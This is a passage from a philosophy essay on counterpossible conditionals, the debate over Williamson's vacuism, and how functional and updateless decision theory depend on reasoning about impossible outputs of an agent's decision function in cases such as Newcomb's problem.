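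Dickson also claims that mathematicians would reject "If there were a largest prime p, p! + 1 would be an infinite set" as the product of faulty reasoning. This seems wrong for the testing use, because after line 3 a classical mathematician has a contradiction and can validly derive anything from it. So in proofs, counterpossibles behave much as vacuists say. To defend vacuism, Williamson would have to show that counterpossibles have no other legitimate use, and neither the sum nor Euclid's proof shows this. Brogaard and Salerno still need an account of closeness that handles the proof correctly.

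### The rocket and the planet

"Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it continued on its course, it would also have hit Phosphorus. Williamson takes this to show that counterfactuals are transparent, meaning that they are about the object named and not how we describe it. If they were opaque, the inference would need further defence.

Brogaard and Salerno accept the inference because the rocket could have continued on its course. They say that all the usual rules for counterfactuals hold when the antecedent is possible, and that only counterpossibles are opaque.

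Williamson objects that Brogaard and Salerno's account gives "if" a hybrid semantics. For possible antecedents, closeness depends on objective similarities between worlds, as in Lewis, while for impossible ones it depends partly on what is a priori* for the speaker. But people notice no change of standard when an antecedent happens to be impossible, and often they don't know that it is. If the two kinds of closeness are so different, it is puzzling that the same way of thinking works for both. Brogaard and Salerno could avoid the hybrid by saying that ordinary counterfactuals are opaque too, but then there should be convincing examples, and Williamson finds none in their paper.

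One of Brogaard and Salerno's own examples makes this problem worse. On Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the watery stuff is XYZ, some thirsty inhabitants die before they reach a lake. Would they have found water if they had reached it? Brogaard and Salerno say that philosophers answer no, because they hold fixed that water is H2O, while other people answer yes, because for them "water" is a priori* equivalent to "watery stuff". The inhabitants could have reached the lake, so here the epistemic standard affects a counterfactual with a possible antecedent. Perhaps "water" just means something different to the two groups. If it doesn't, the epistemic standard is not restricted to counterpossibles after all.

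Berto and colleagues deny that the rocket inference is valid as it stands. They say it has a suppressed premise, that the rocket could have continued on its course. They also assume the "Strangeness of Impossibility Condition", which says that every possible world is closer than any impossible one. Given both assumptions, the closest worlds where the rocket continues on its course are all possible. Hesperus is Phosphorus in every possible world, so replacing one name with the other preserves truth. It may not do so when the antecedent is impossible. For example, if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus, but it does not follow that Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus.

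They also deny that opacity must come from something epistemic. If Hesperus is Phosphorus, then Hesperus not being Phosphorus is a way things could not be, and an impossible world can be that way whatever anyone thinks or knows. Philosophers who study grounding, the relation between a fact and the facts that explain it, already use opaque constructions that are not about minds or language.

This is a good answer for a non-vacuist whose semantics is not epistemic. It doesn't help Brogaard and Salerno, who describe their account as partly epistemic. They would also need to add the Strangeness condition, since their definition does not rank possible worlds against impossible ones. That condition seems to have exceptions, as in the case of the program that prints a message if it proves its Gödel sentence.

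Another of Williamson's examples, which applies to both accounts, uses "furze" and "gorse", two words for the same shrub. "If this were furze but not gorse, it would be furze but not gorse" is trivially true. Replacing the last word with its synonym changes the consequent to "it would be furze but not furze", which will usually be false at the closest worlds. If sentences get their meanings from the meanings of their parts, exchanging synonyms should never change a truth-value. Williamson concludes that a semantics built on arbitrary sets of sentences treats the conditional almost like a quotation. Non-vacuists could reply that no two words are perfectly synonymous, but that is a large claim about language to accept in order to defend a theory of counterpossibles.

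### Deduction under a supposition

The third argument concerns the logic of counterfactuals. Lewis's argument about contradictions relied on closure, the rule that lets us reason deductively from the consequences of a supposition to further consequences. Write ∧ for "and". In symbols, the rule is:

If (B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ) ⊃ C is a logical truth, then so is ((A □→ B₁) ∧ … ∧ (A □→ Bₙ)) ⊃ (A □→ C).

The closure rule lets us infer line 3 of Euclid's proof from lines 1 and 2. But it would also make it true that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining. Berto and colleagues point out that to avoid this result, we must give up closure, classical logic, or the principle that every supposition counterfactually implies itself, and they give up closure.

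In Brogaard and Salerno's semantics, possible worlds obey classical logic and a standard modal logic. At an impossible world, the model assigns a truth-value to each sentence directly, so "A and B" can be true there when A is not. As a result, even "If A and B were the case, A would be the case" is no longer a law. Two principles still hold: every supposition counterfactually implies itself, and modus ponens is valid for counterfactuals. We can therefore infer "not A" from "If A were the case, B would be" and "not B", which is the last step of Euclid's proof.

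Given the Strangeness condition, closure holds whenever we add the premise that the antecedent is possible (◊A). Impossible worlds then make no difference, and we can reason exactly as Lewis does.

In mathematics we often cannot supply that premise, because we do not yet know whether a conjecture is possible, but we can assume provisionally that it is. If we assume that p could be the largest prime, the ordinary rules apply, and it follows that p! + 1 would be both prime and composite. A possible supposition cannot have an impossible consequence, so p could not be the largest prime. We can therefore prove the theorem without unrestricted closure. But logic alone does not then entitle us to keep asserting line 3, so a non-vacuist who wants to do so must appeal to context.

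Williamson regards this logic as ad hoc, and asks how we could have come to use such an odd conditional. But he also has to restrict his own closure rule, for languages with words like "actually". "It is raining but not actually raining" is logically false whenever anyone says it, but on a dry day it could have rained without raining in our actual world. Closure would imply that if this had happened, a contradiction would have been true. Williamson has an independent reason for his restriction, since the same words create logical truths that are not necessary, and these cause trouble for modal logic generally. The non-vacuist's reason is only that some counterpossibles seem false. A weaker logic is a real disadvantage, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how far we can trust those judgments.

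### Whether the judgments are mistakes

Williamson thinks that our judgments that some counterpossibles are false come from a rule of thumb he calls the suppositional procedure. To assess "If A were the case, B would be", we suppose A, ask whether B holds under that supposition, and give the conditional the same verdict. When we imagine Hobbes squaring the circle in secret, we reject "the children cared", so we also reject "If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, the children would have cared". We might equally have imagined him doing some ordinary geometry, because the impossibility plays no part in our thinking. It follows from the procedure that we should reject one of "If A were the case, B would be" and "If A were the case, B would not be" if we accept the other. This simpler rule works well when A is possible. According to vacuism, both conditionals are true when A is impossible,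 so the rule leads us to reject a truth.

To show that such rules misfire, Williamson points to cases where he thinks we should overrule them:

- "Every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs" sounds false, because we accept that every dolphin there lacks them. But if it were false, some dolphin in Oxford would lack arms and legs, and there are no dolphins in Oxford.
- "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too" also sounds false, since consecutive numbers are never both multiples of 3. Yet 289 is 288 + 1, and 288 is a multiple of 3, so if 289 were divisible by 3, 1 would be as well, and therefore so would 290.
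- "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" both seem true, although the simpler rule tells us to reject one.

Williamson suggests that when an impossible supposition implies both B and its negation, we accept whichever we reach first and stop. On his view, non-vacuists then mistake a difference in how easily we reach a conclusion for a difference in how close worlds are.

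The example about 289 persuades only those who already think we should hold all of arithmetic fixed. Berto and colleagues make a similar complaint about the dolphin example. No dolphins are in Oxford, but whether a counterpossible has any circumstances to apply to is the question in dispute. They also call the simpler rule ad hoc. This is less fair, because Williamson cites psychological evidence that people treat such pairs of conditionals as inconsistent in general. They also object that we can judge the Hobbes sentence directly, without first judging its opposite. The suppositional procedure allows this, since we can reject the consequent under the supposition and stop there.

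Their best counterexample is the pair "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday", both of which seem false. Under the simpler rule, we reject one conditional only after we accept the other, and here we accept neither. The supposition also gives us no reason to reject both "It is Tuesday" and "It is not Tuesday". Williamson could say that these conditionals merely seem unsupported, but he would then need to explain why people call them false.

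In *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, Torza (2026) raises a difficulty based on Williamson's own views about necessity. Williamson holds that something is necessary just when it would still be the case whatever else were the case, and that we learn what is necessary by assessing counterfactuals. It is necessary, for example, that Hesperus is Phosphorus. To judge this necessary, we must accept that it would hold under every supposition, including the supposition that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. But we accept that if Hesperus were not Phosphorus, it would not be Phosphorus. We must then, by the simpler rule, reject the claim that it would be Phosphorus. So we conclude that the identity is not necessary, and the same reasoning makes every truth look contingent. Since we do judge some things necessary, we cannot be following the rule without exception.

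Torza traces the problem to the assumption that we reject inconsistent pairs of statements under every supposition. But we accept both "it is round" and "it is square" when we suppose that a figure is a round square. Torza proposes that we reject such pairs only when the supposition is consistent. The suppositional procedure then need not lead to wrong verdicts about counterpossibles, whether or not vacuism is true.

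Williamson has a partial answer. He says that we can override the heuristic, and that we do so when we ask whether something could have been the case, by looking for more consequences after finding one. This explains how we can judge some things necessary, but it makes the Hobbes sentence harder to explain. People who know that nobody can square the circle still find it false that the children would have cared. If knowing that a supposition is impossible normally makes us tolerate inconsistent consequences, that knowledge should weaken their impression that the sentence is false, and it seems not to.

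Dickson adds that experts make these judgments in their work. One example, from Tan, is Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom, which Tan takes to be inconsistent because it combines classical and quantum assumptions. Physicists reason that if the theory had been true, they would have observed a particular non-zero angular momentum for an electron in its lowest energy state. They observe zero, so they conclude that the theory is false. A vacuist can accept every step, but must also accept that if the theory had been true, they would *not* have observed the non-zero value. Dickson predicts, without survey evidence, that physicists would call that false.

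Mathematics provides more direct evidence. Dickson cites two vacuists, Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne, who talked with mathematicians about the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory. The Banach–Tarski theorem depends on this axiom and says that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Mathematicians tend to agree that if the axiom were false, the theorem would not be provable from the truths of set theory, and they deny that it would be provable. If the axiom is true, it is necessarily true, so they are denying a counterpossible.

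Williamson relies on the authority of mathematicians when they assert the counterfactuals in Euclid's proof, so he needs a reason to discount their judgment when they reject other counterpossibles. His reason is that, on his account, the heuristic goes wrong with counterpossibles only when it makes us reject them. But that is a reason only for someone who already believes that the rejected counterpossibles are true.

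## Logical counterfactuals in functional and updateless decision theory

In some theories of rational choice, an agent should compare what would happen if a mathematical function returned one output or another for a given input. The function can only return the output it does for that input, so all but one of these suppositions are impossible.

The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already filled the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, or left it empty if he expected her to take both.

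According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should do whatever would bring about the best results. She should therefore take both boxes, since she can no longer change what is in the opaque box and gets $1,000 more by taking both, whatever it holds. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should do whatever would be the best news. She should therefore take only the opaque box, since people who do that usually find $1 million in it.

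Functional decision theory (FDT) also favours taking one box, but for a different reason. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that turns beliefs and goals into an action. The predictor accurately models the agent, so he in effect computes the same function, just as two calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. The agent should ask which output of the function would lead to the best outcome. If the function returned "one-box", a predictor who is right 99% of the time would probably have filled the box, and she could expect $990,000. If it returned "two-box", she could expect $11,000.

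Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, writes the expected utility of an option a in a decision situation Δ as:

FDT(Δ, a) = Σₛ P(s ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) · V(a, s)

V(a, s) is the value of taking option a in state s. The function δ is the agent's decision algorithm, which gives each option a score, and "argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a" means that a gets the highest score. The double bar means "on the supposition that". For simplicity, Kocurek takes P(s ‖ A) to be the probability that s would be the case if A were. The formula for CDT is the same, except that the agent supposes only that she takes option a.

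CDT needs only ordinary counterfactuals, because an agent could have taken a different option. FDT also needs counterpossibles, because which option δ scores highest is a mathematical fact, and if that option is not a, it could not have been a. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge "the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning" and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) agree that FDT needs a better theory of counterpossibles, unless someone finds another way to specify FDT.

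Vacuism would make the formula useless to an agent who knows what δ returns. If δ returns "two-box", then "If δ had returned 'one-box', the box would have been full" and "If δ had returned 'one-box', the box would have been empty" would both be true, and she should give each a probability of 1. The decision theorist Schwarz raises the same worry in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If supposing that FDT gives a certain output works like supposition in a proof by contradiction, everything would follow, including that the box contains a round square.

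Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false. In Dickson's terms, they are testing a hypothesis, whereas an FDT agent may have to suppose something she could refute by running her own code.

### Searching for proofs

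Updateless decision theory (UDT) has the same problem. Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently had the idea that an agent should choose the output of her algorithm and not just a physical act. A UDT agent also chooses a policy, which assigns an action to each possible observation. She judges the policy as she would have before observing anything. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of UDT.

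Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a version of UDT that uses provable material conditionals in place of counterfactuals. Let A() be the agent's program, which computes an action, and let E() be a program for the whole environment, including the agent, which computes an outcome. The agent then proceeds as follows:

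1. List the outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome o, check for each action a whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves "if A() = a, then E() = o".
3. Take the first action for which there is a proof. If there are no proofs for any outcome, take the alphabetically first action.

Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The copy does whatever the agent does, so there is no proof that either action leads to 3. There is a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so she cooperates. No computer could run this search in general, because it requires knowing when no proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein intend it as a definition of a good decision, not a practical method.

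The search can go wrong when it evaluates a different program. Suppose that the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and that the program under evaluation always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that this program does not return Med. It therefore proves "if A() = Med, then E() = 3", because a material conditional with a false antecedent is true. If the search checks Med before High, it picks Med as the best action. This is the formal counterpart of vacuism, because axioms that refute an antecedent prove every conditional with that antecedent.

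The problem disappears when A() is the searching program itself. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that the agent does not take action a. It would then also prove, vacuously, that a leads to the best outcome, so the search would stop at the best outcome and return either a or some other action that provably leads there. It cannot return a, because arithmetic would then have proved something false. So it returns the other action, and the agent gets the best outcome. If arithmetic refutes none of the actions, none of the proofs the search finds are vacuous.

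So an agent can sometimes choose well using a conditional that behaves as vacuists say, provided that she cannot prove in advance which actions she will not take. But the method works only where outcomes are provable. In an environment with chance events, she would have to calculate her expected utility given that A() = a, and this condition has probability zero for any action she does not take. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a satisfactory version of UDT probably needs a better understanding of counterpossibles.

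### Newcomb's problem with impossible worlds

*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) already proposed impossible worlds as one way to repair causal decision theory, which seems to require agents to deny deterministic theories such as Newtonian physics, however confident they are that these theories are true. This is because, on the standard semantics, if determinism is true, the laws of nature would have been different had you acted differently. With impossible worlds, the laws could stay the same.

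Yudkowsky and Soares cite earlier work by Brogaard and Salerno but don't use their semantics. The following application goes beyond both papers. Suppose that the predictor is perfect, that the agent's function f in fact returns "two-box", and that the opaque box is therefore empty. Let "full" mean "not empty", and consider the sentence "If f had returned 'one-box', the box would have been full."

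Suppose first that we hold the box's being empty fixed. Any world where it is full then conflicts with an additional background fact, so it is not among the closest worlds. The sentence is false, and the box would still have been empty. Returning "one-box" would have earned the agent nothing, while "two-box" earns her $1,000, so she should take both boxes, as CDT recommends.

Now suppose we hold fixed only the link between the function and the prediction, which is that the box is full if and only if f returns "one-box". Compare two worlds that contain both this link and "f returns 'one-box'", where the box is full in the first and empty in the second. The link alone is consistent with either a full or an empty box, so the worlds tie on the background facts. But the link and "f returns 'one-box'" together a priori* imply that the box is full, and only the first world preserves this implication.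 That world is closer, so the sentence is true. Returning "one-box" would have earned $1,000,000, and the advice is now to take one box.

This second result requires a generous reading of the tie-breaker. We must allow several sentences to jointly imply another, as Baras suggests, and count only the implication at issue, because there are infinitely many implications in total.

The definition of closeness is therefore compatible with either answer to Newcomb's problem, depending on which background facts we choose. Yudkowsky and Soares have a rule for this choice. When an agent imagines a different output, she should imagine changes in everything that depends on the output, and in nothing else. Under this rule, she should not hold the contents of the box fixed. But to apply the rule, she must already know what depends on the output, which is what she needed the theory of counterpossibles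 to work out.

The rule is most surprising when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares still think she should leave the $1,000, because a predictor who expected her to take both boxes would probably not have put the million in the other one. In an ordinary conversation, people would surely hold fixed what they can see. An FDT agent must not hold it fixed, so she cannot rely on the standards of ordinary conversation to choose her background facts.

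An agent who knows her own code has a further problem. The definition of f and elementary arithmetic together imply that f returns "two-box", and if we add the link, they also imply that the box is empty. By Baras's result about background facts, it is then true that if f had returned "one-box", the box would still have been empty, even though nobody chose to hold its contents fixed. To get FDT's answer, the agent has to set aside either the definition of f or some of arithmetic, and Brogaard and Salerno do not say which.

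Baras's other main result is that adding actual truths never moves a world further away. This causes a problem even when we hold only the link fixed. If we add "the box is empty", which is actually true, to the closest world where the box is full, the new world is also among the closest. It follows that if f had returned "one-box", the box would have been full *and* might have been empty. Baras's amendment avoids this by counting the contradiction against the new world, provided that some other world has no clashes.

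### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

Schwarz also doubts that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something impossible. The agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since otherwise she could not calculate anything. But those axioms may imply that the supposition is false. She would then be certain of the axioms without being certain of what they imply, which the rules of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT satisfies James Joyce's representation theorem, which derives expected utility from constraints on preference and belief, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

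Kocurek states the objection most simply by supposing that A and not-A are both true. Their conjunction then has probability 1, and a conjunction is never more probable than its parts, so A and not-A each have probability 1. But their probabilities must add up to 1.

Kocurek replies by distinguishing the agent's "not" from the theorist's. At an impossible world, the agent's sentences "A" and "not A" may both be true. The theorist, who describes that world in classical logic, says that "A" is true there and denies that it is untrue there. The laws of probability apply to the theorist's descriptions, so the agent's contradiction can have probability 1, while the claim that "A" both is and is not true at a world has probability 0.

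Kocurek's reply fits Brogaard and Salerno's worlds well. If worlds are sets of sentences, we can divide a total probability of 1 among them, and let the probability of a sentence be the total for the worlds that contain it. The probabilities of sets of worlds then obey the usual laws, even if the worlds themselves are incoherent. But an agent also needs to know what each world is worth to her, and it is not obvious what a world is worth if a box in it is both full and empty. So the closest worlds must also be consistent about the payoffs, and the original tie-breaker does not guarantee this. Nor does the reply save Joyce's theorem by itself, since someone would have to show that the theorem still holds when the agent's own sentences do not behave classically.

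Kocurek also doubts that the lack of an agreed theory is a serious obstacle, because philosophers have proposed many. Besides accounts based on similarity between worlds, some extend causal models to mathematical facts, and logicians are still developing formal systems, such as the one in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). Kocurek prefers to treat an impossible supposition as a shift in how we interpret our words. To suppose that f returns "one-box", an agent would look for reasonable interpretations on which that sentence is true, and then check whether the box is full on those interpretations. Kocurek accepts that context determines which interpretations are reasonable. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would have to decide whether reinterpreting "f" also changes what the predictor computed, which is much like choosing the background facts.

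### Letting the algorithm vary

FDT may not need counterpossibles. In the formula, δ names the particular function the agent actually uses. But the phrase "the agent's algorithm" can refer to whichever algorithm she uses in the world under discussion, just as "the winner" refers to different people in different worlds. Kocurek points out that on this reading, "The agent's algorithm returns 'one-box'" describes an ordinary possibility, since she could have used a different algorithm. The predictor would then have studied that algorithm and filled the box. Schwarz similarly suggests that the agent should suppose only that she is the kind of agent who takes one box.

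Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a variant of this kind, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function. They argue that the predictor is predicting her *actual* function, so she would have to imagine him predicting that this function behaves differently, which is again impossible. This objection seems weak if the predictor made his prediction by studying the agent, because if she had been using another function at the time, he would have studied that one.

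The objection is stronger when two agents have no such connection. Suppose two civilisations on opposite sides of the universe independently build agents that use the same function. If one agent had used a different function, the other would have acted the same way, so this possibility gives neither agent a reason to cooperate. They do have a reason if they consider the impossible supposition that the shared function returns a different output, because that would change what both agents do.

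Schwarz regards this feature as a fault. In his example, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable life to not existing, so FDT recommends that he have children. If he supposed only that he himself were a different kind of agent, he would hold his father's decision fixed. Anyone who wants the two distant agents to cooperate has to explain why this case is different.

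The impossible supposition also comes back for an agent who is certain that she would still be using δ whatever her algorithm returned. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. Few people satisfy it, because few know what their decision algorithm is. An artificial agent with access to its source code might, and FDT's proponents developed the theory partly with such agents in mind. But the agent must also be certain that its code would have been the same if the output had been different, even though the code could have been different, whereas the same code could not have returned a different output. As Kocurek notes, this violates the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, which puts every possible world closer than any impossible one. Someone who accepts that condition can therefore say that even an agent who has read its code should suppose that the code was different.

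### Stipulating what depends on what

Yudkowsky and Soares's own working solution is to give the agent a graph of what depends on what, a method they borrow from Judea Pearl's work on causation. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. To find out what an action would do, we set its value directly, recalculate everything downstream, and leave the rest unchanged. An FDT agent does the same with a node that represents the output of its decision function. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this node to the agent's act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of the box. Setting the node to "one-box" makes it 99% likely that the box is full, so the agent takes one box.

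This procedure does not depend on whether any English counterpossible is true. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent's hypothetical scenarios to notes on scratch paper. Even if Williamson is right that all counterpossibles are true, a programmer could still build an agent that calculates this way, so the dispute over vacuism doesn't decide whether FDT is workable.

FDT needs a graph that shows logical dependence. Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for logical dependence when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Soares and Fallenstein describe some of the difficulties. An opponent may run the agent's algorithm in another programming language or in a deliberately obscure form. It may copy the agent 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise. Or it may base its choice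 on a rough model of the agent without containing the agent's algorithm. Schwarz adds that the same function gives outputs for other decision problems. If we suppose that it returns something different for one problem, we need to know whether its other outputs stay the same. If they change too, an agent might choose an act because of its advantages in a different situation.

In the worked example, drawing an arrow from the function to the prediction has the same effect as holding the link fixed. The graph makes that choice explicit and gives the agent a definite calculation, but it does not justify the choice.

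### Doing without logical counterfactuals

An agent that has read its own code can avoid supposing something impossible by treating the code as dependent on its policy. If it had acted differently, its policy would have been different, so it would have had and read different code. Every scenario it considers is then consistent.

However, a world where the agent has different code may also differ in other ways. Suppose an agent has learned from long experience that the left-hand path gives larger rewards. A world where its code sends it down the right-hand path despite that experience might be very unusual, perhaps with much larger rewards on the right. The agent could then choose the right-hand path because of rewards that do not exist in its actual situation. To avoid this mistake, it has to know which differences to ignore, so it needs something like a measure of closeness even though all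 the worlds are possible.

A more practical approach starts with CDT and departs from it only given good evidence that another process computes the same thing as the agent. Engineers can already look for such evidence by comparing source code, testing two programs on many inputs, or checking a predictor's record in randomised trials. If a predictor simulates the agent, the agent treats its choice and the simulation's as changing together, weights this by how likely they are to match, and takes one box. If the predictor only looks for a gene that is common among people who take two boxes, it isn't computing the same thing as the agent, so the agent takes both.

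This alternative gives the most usable guidance about which links to hold fixed, because it ties them to evidence that someone could collect. But evidence that two processes always agree does not by itself show that they would still have agreed if one had returned something else. The agent assumes they would as a rule for making decisions, and a predictor could exploit the rule by rewarding agents for departing from it.
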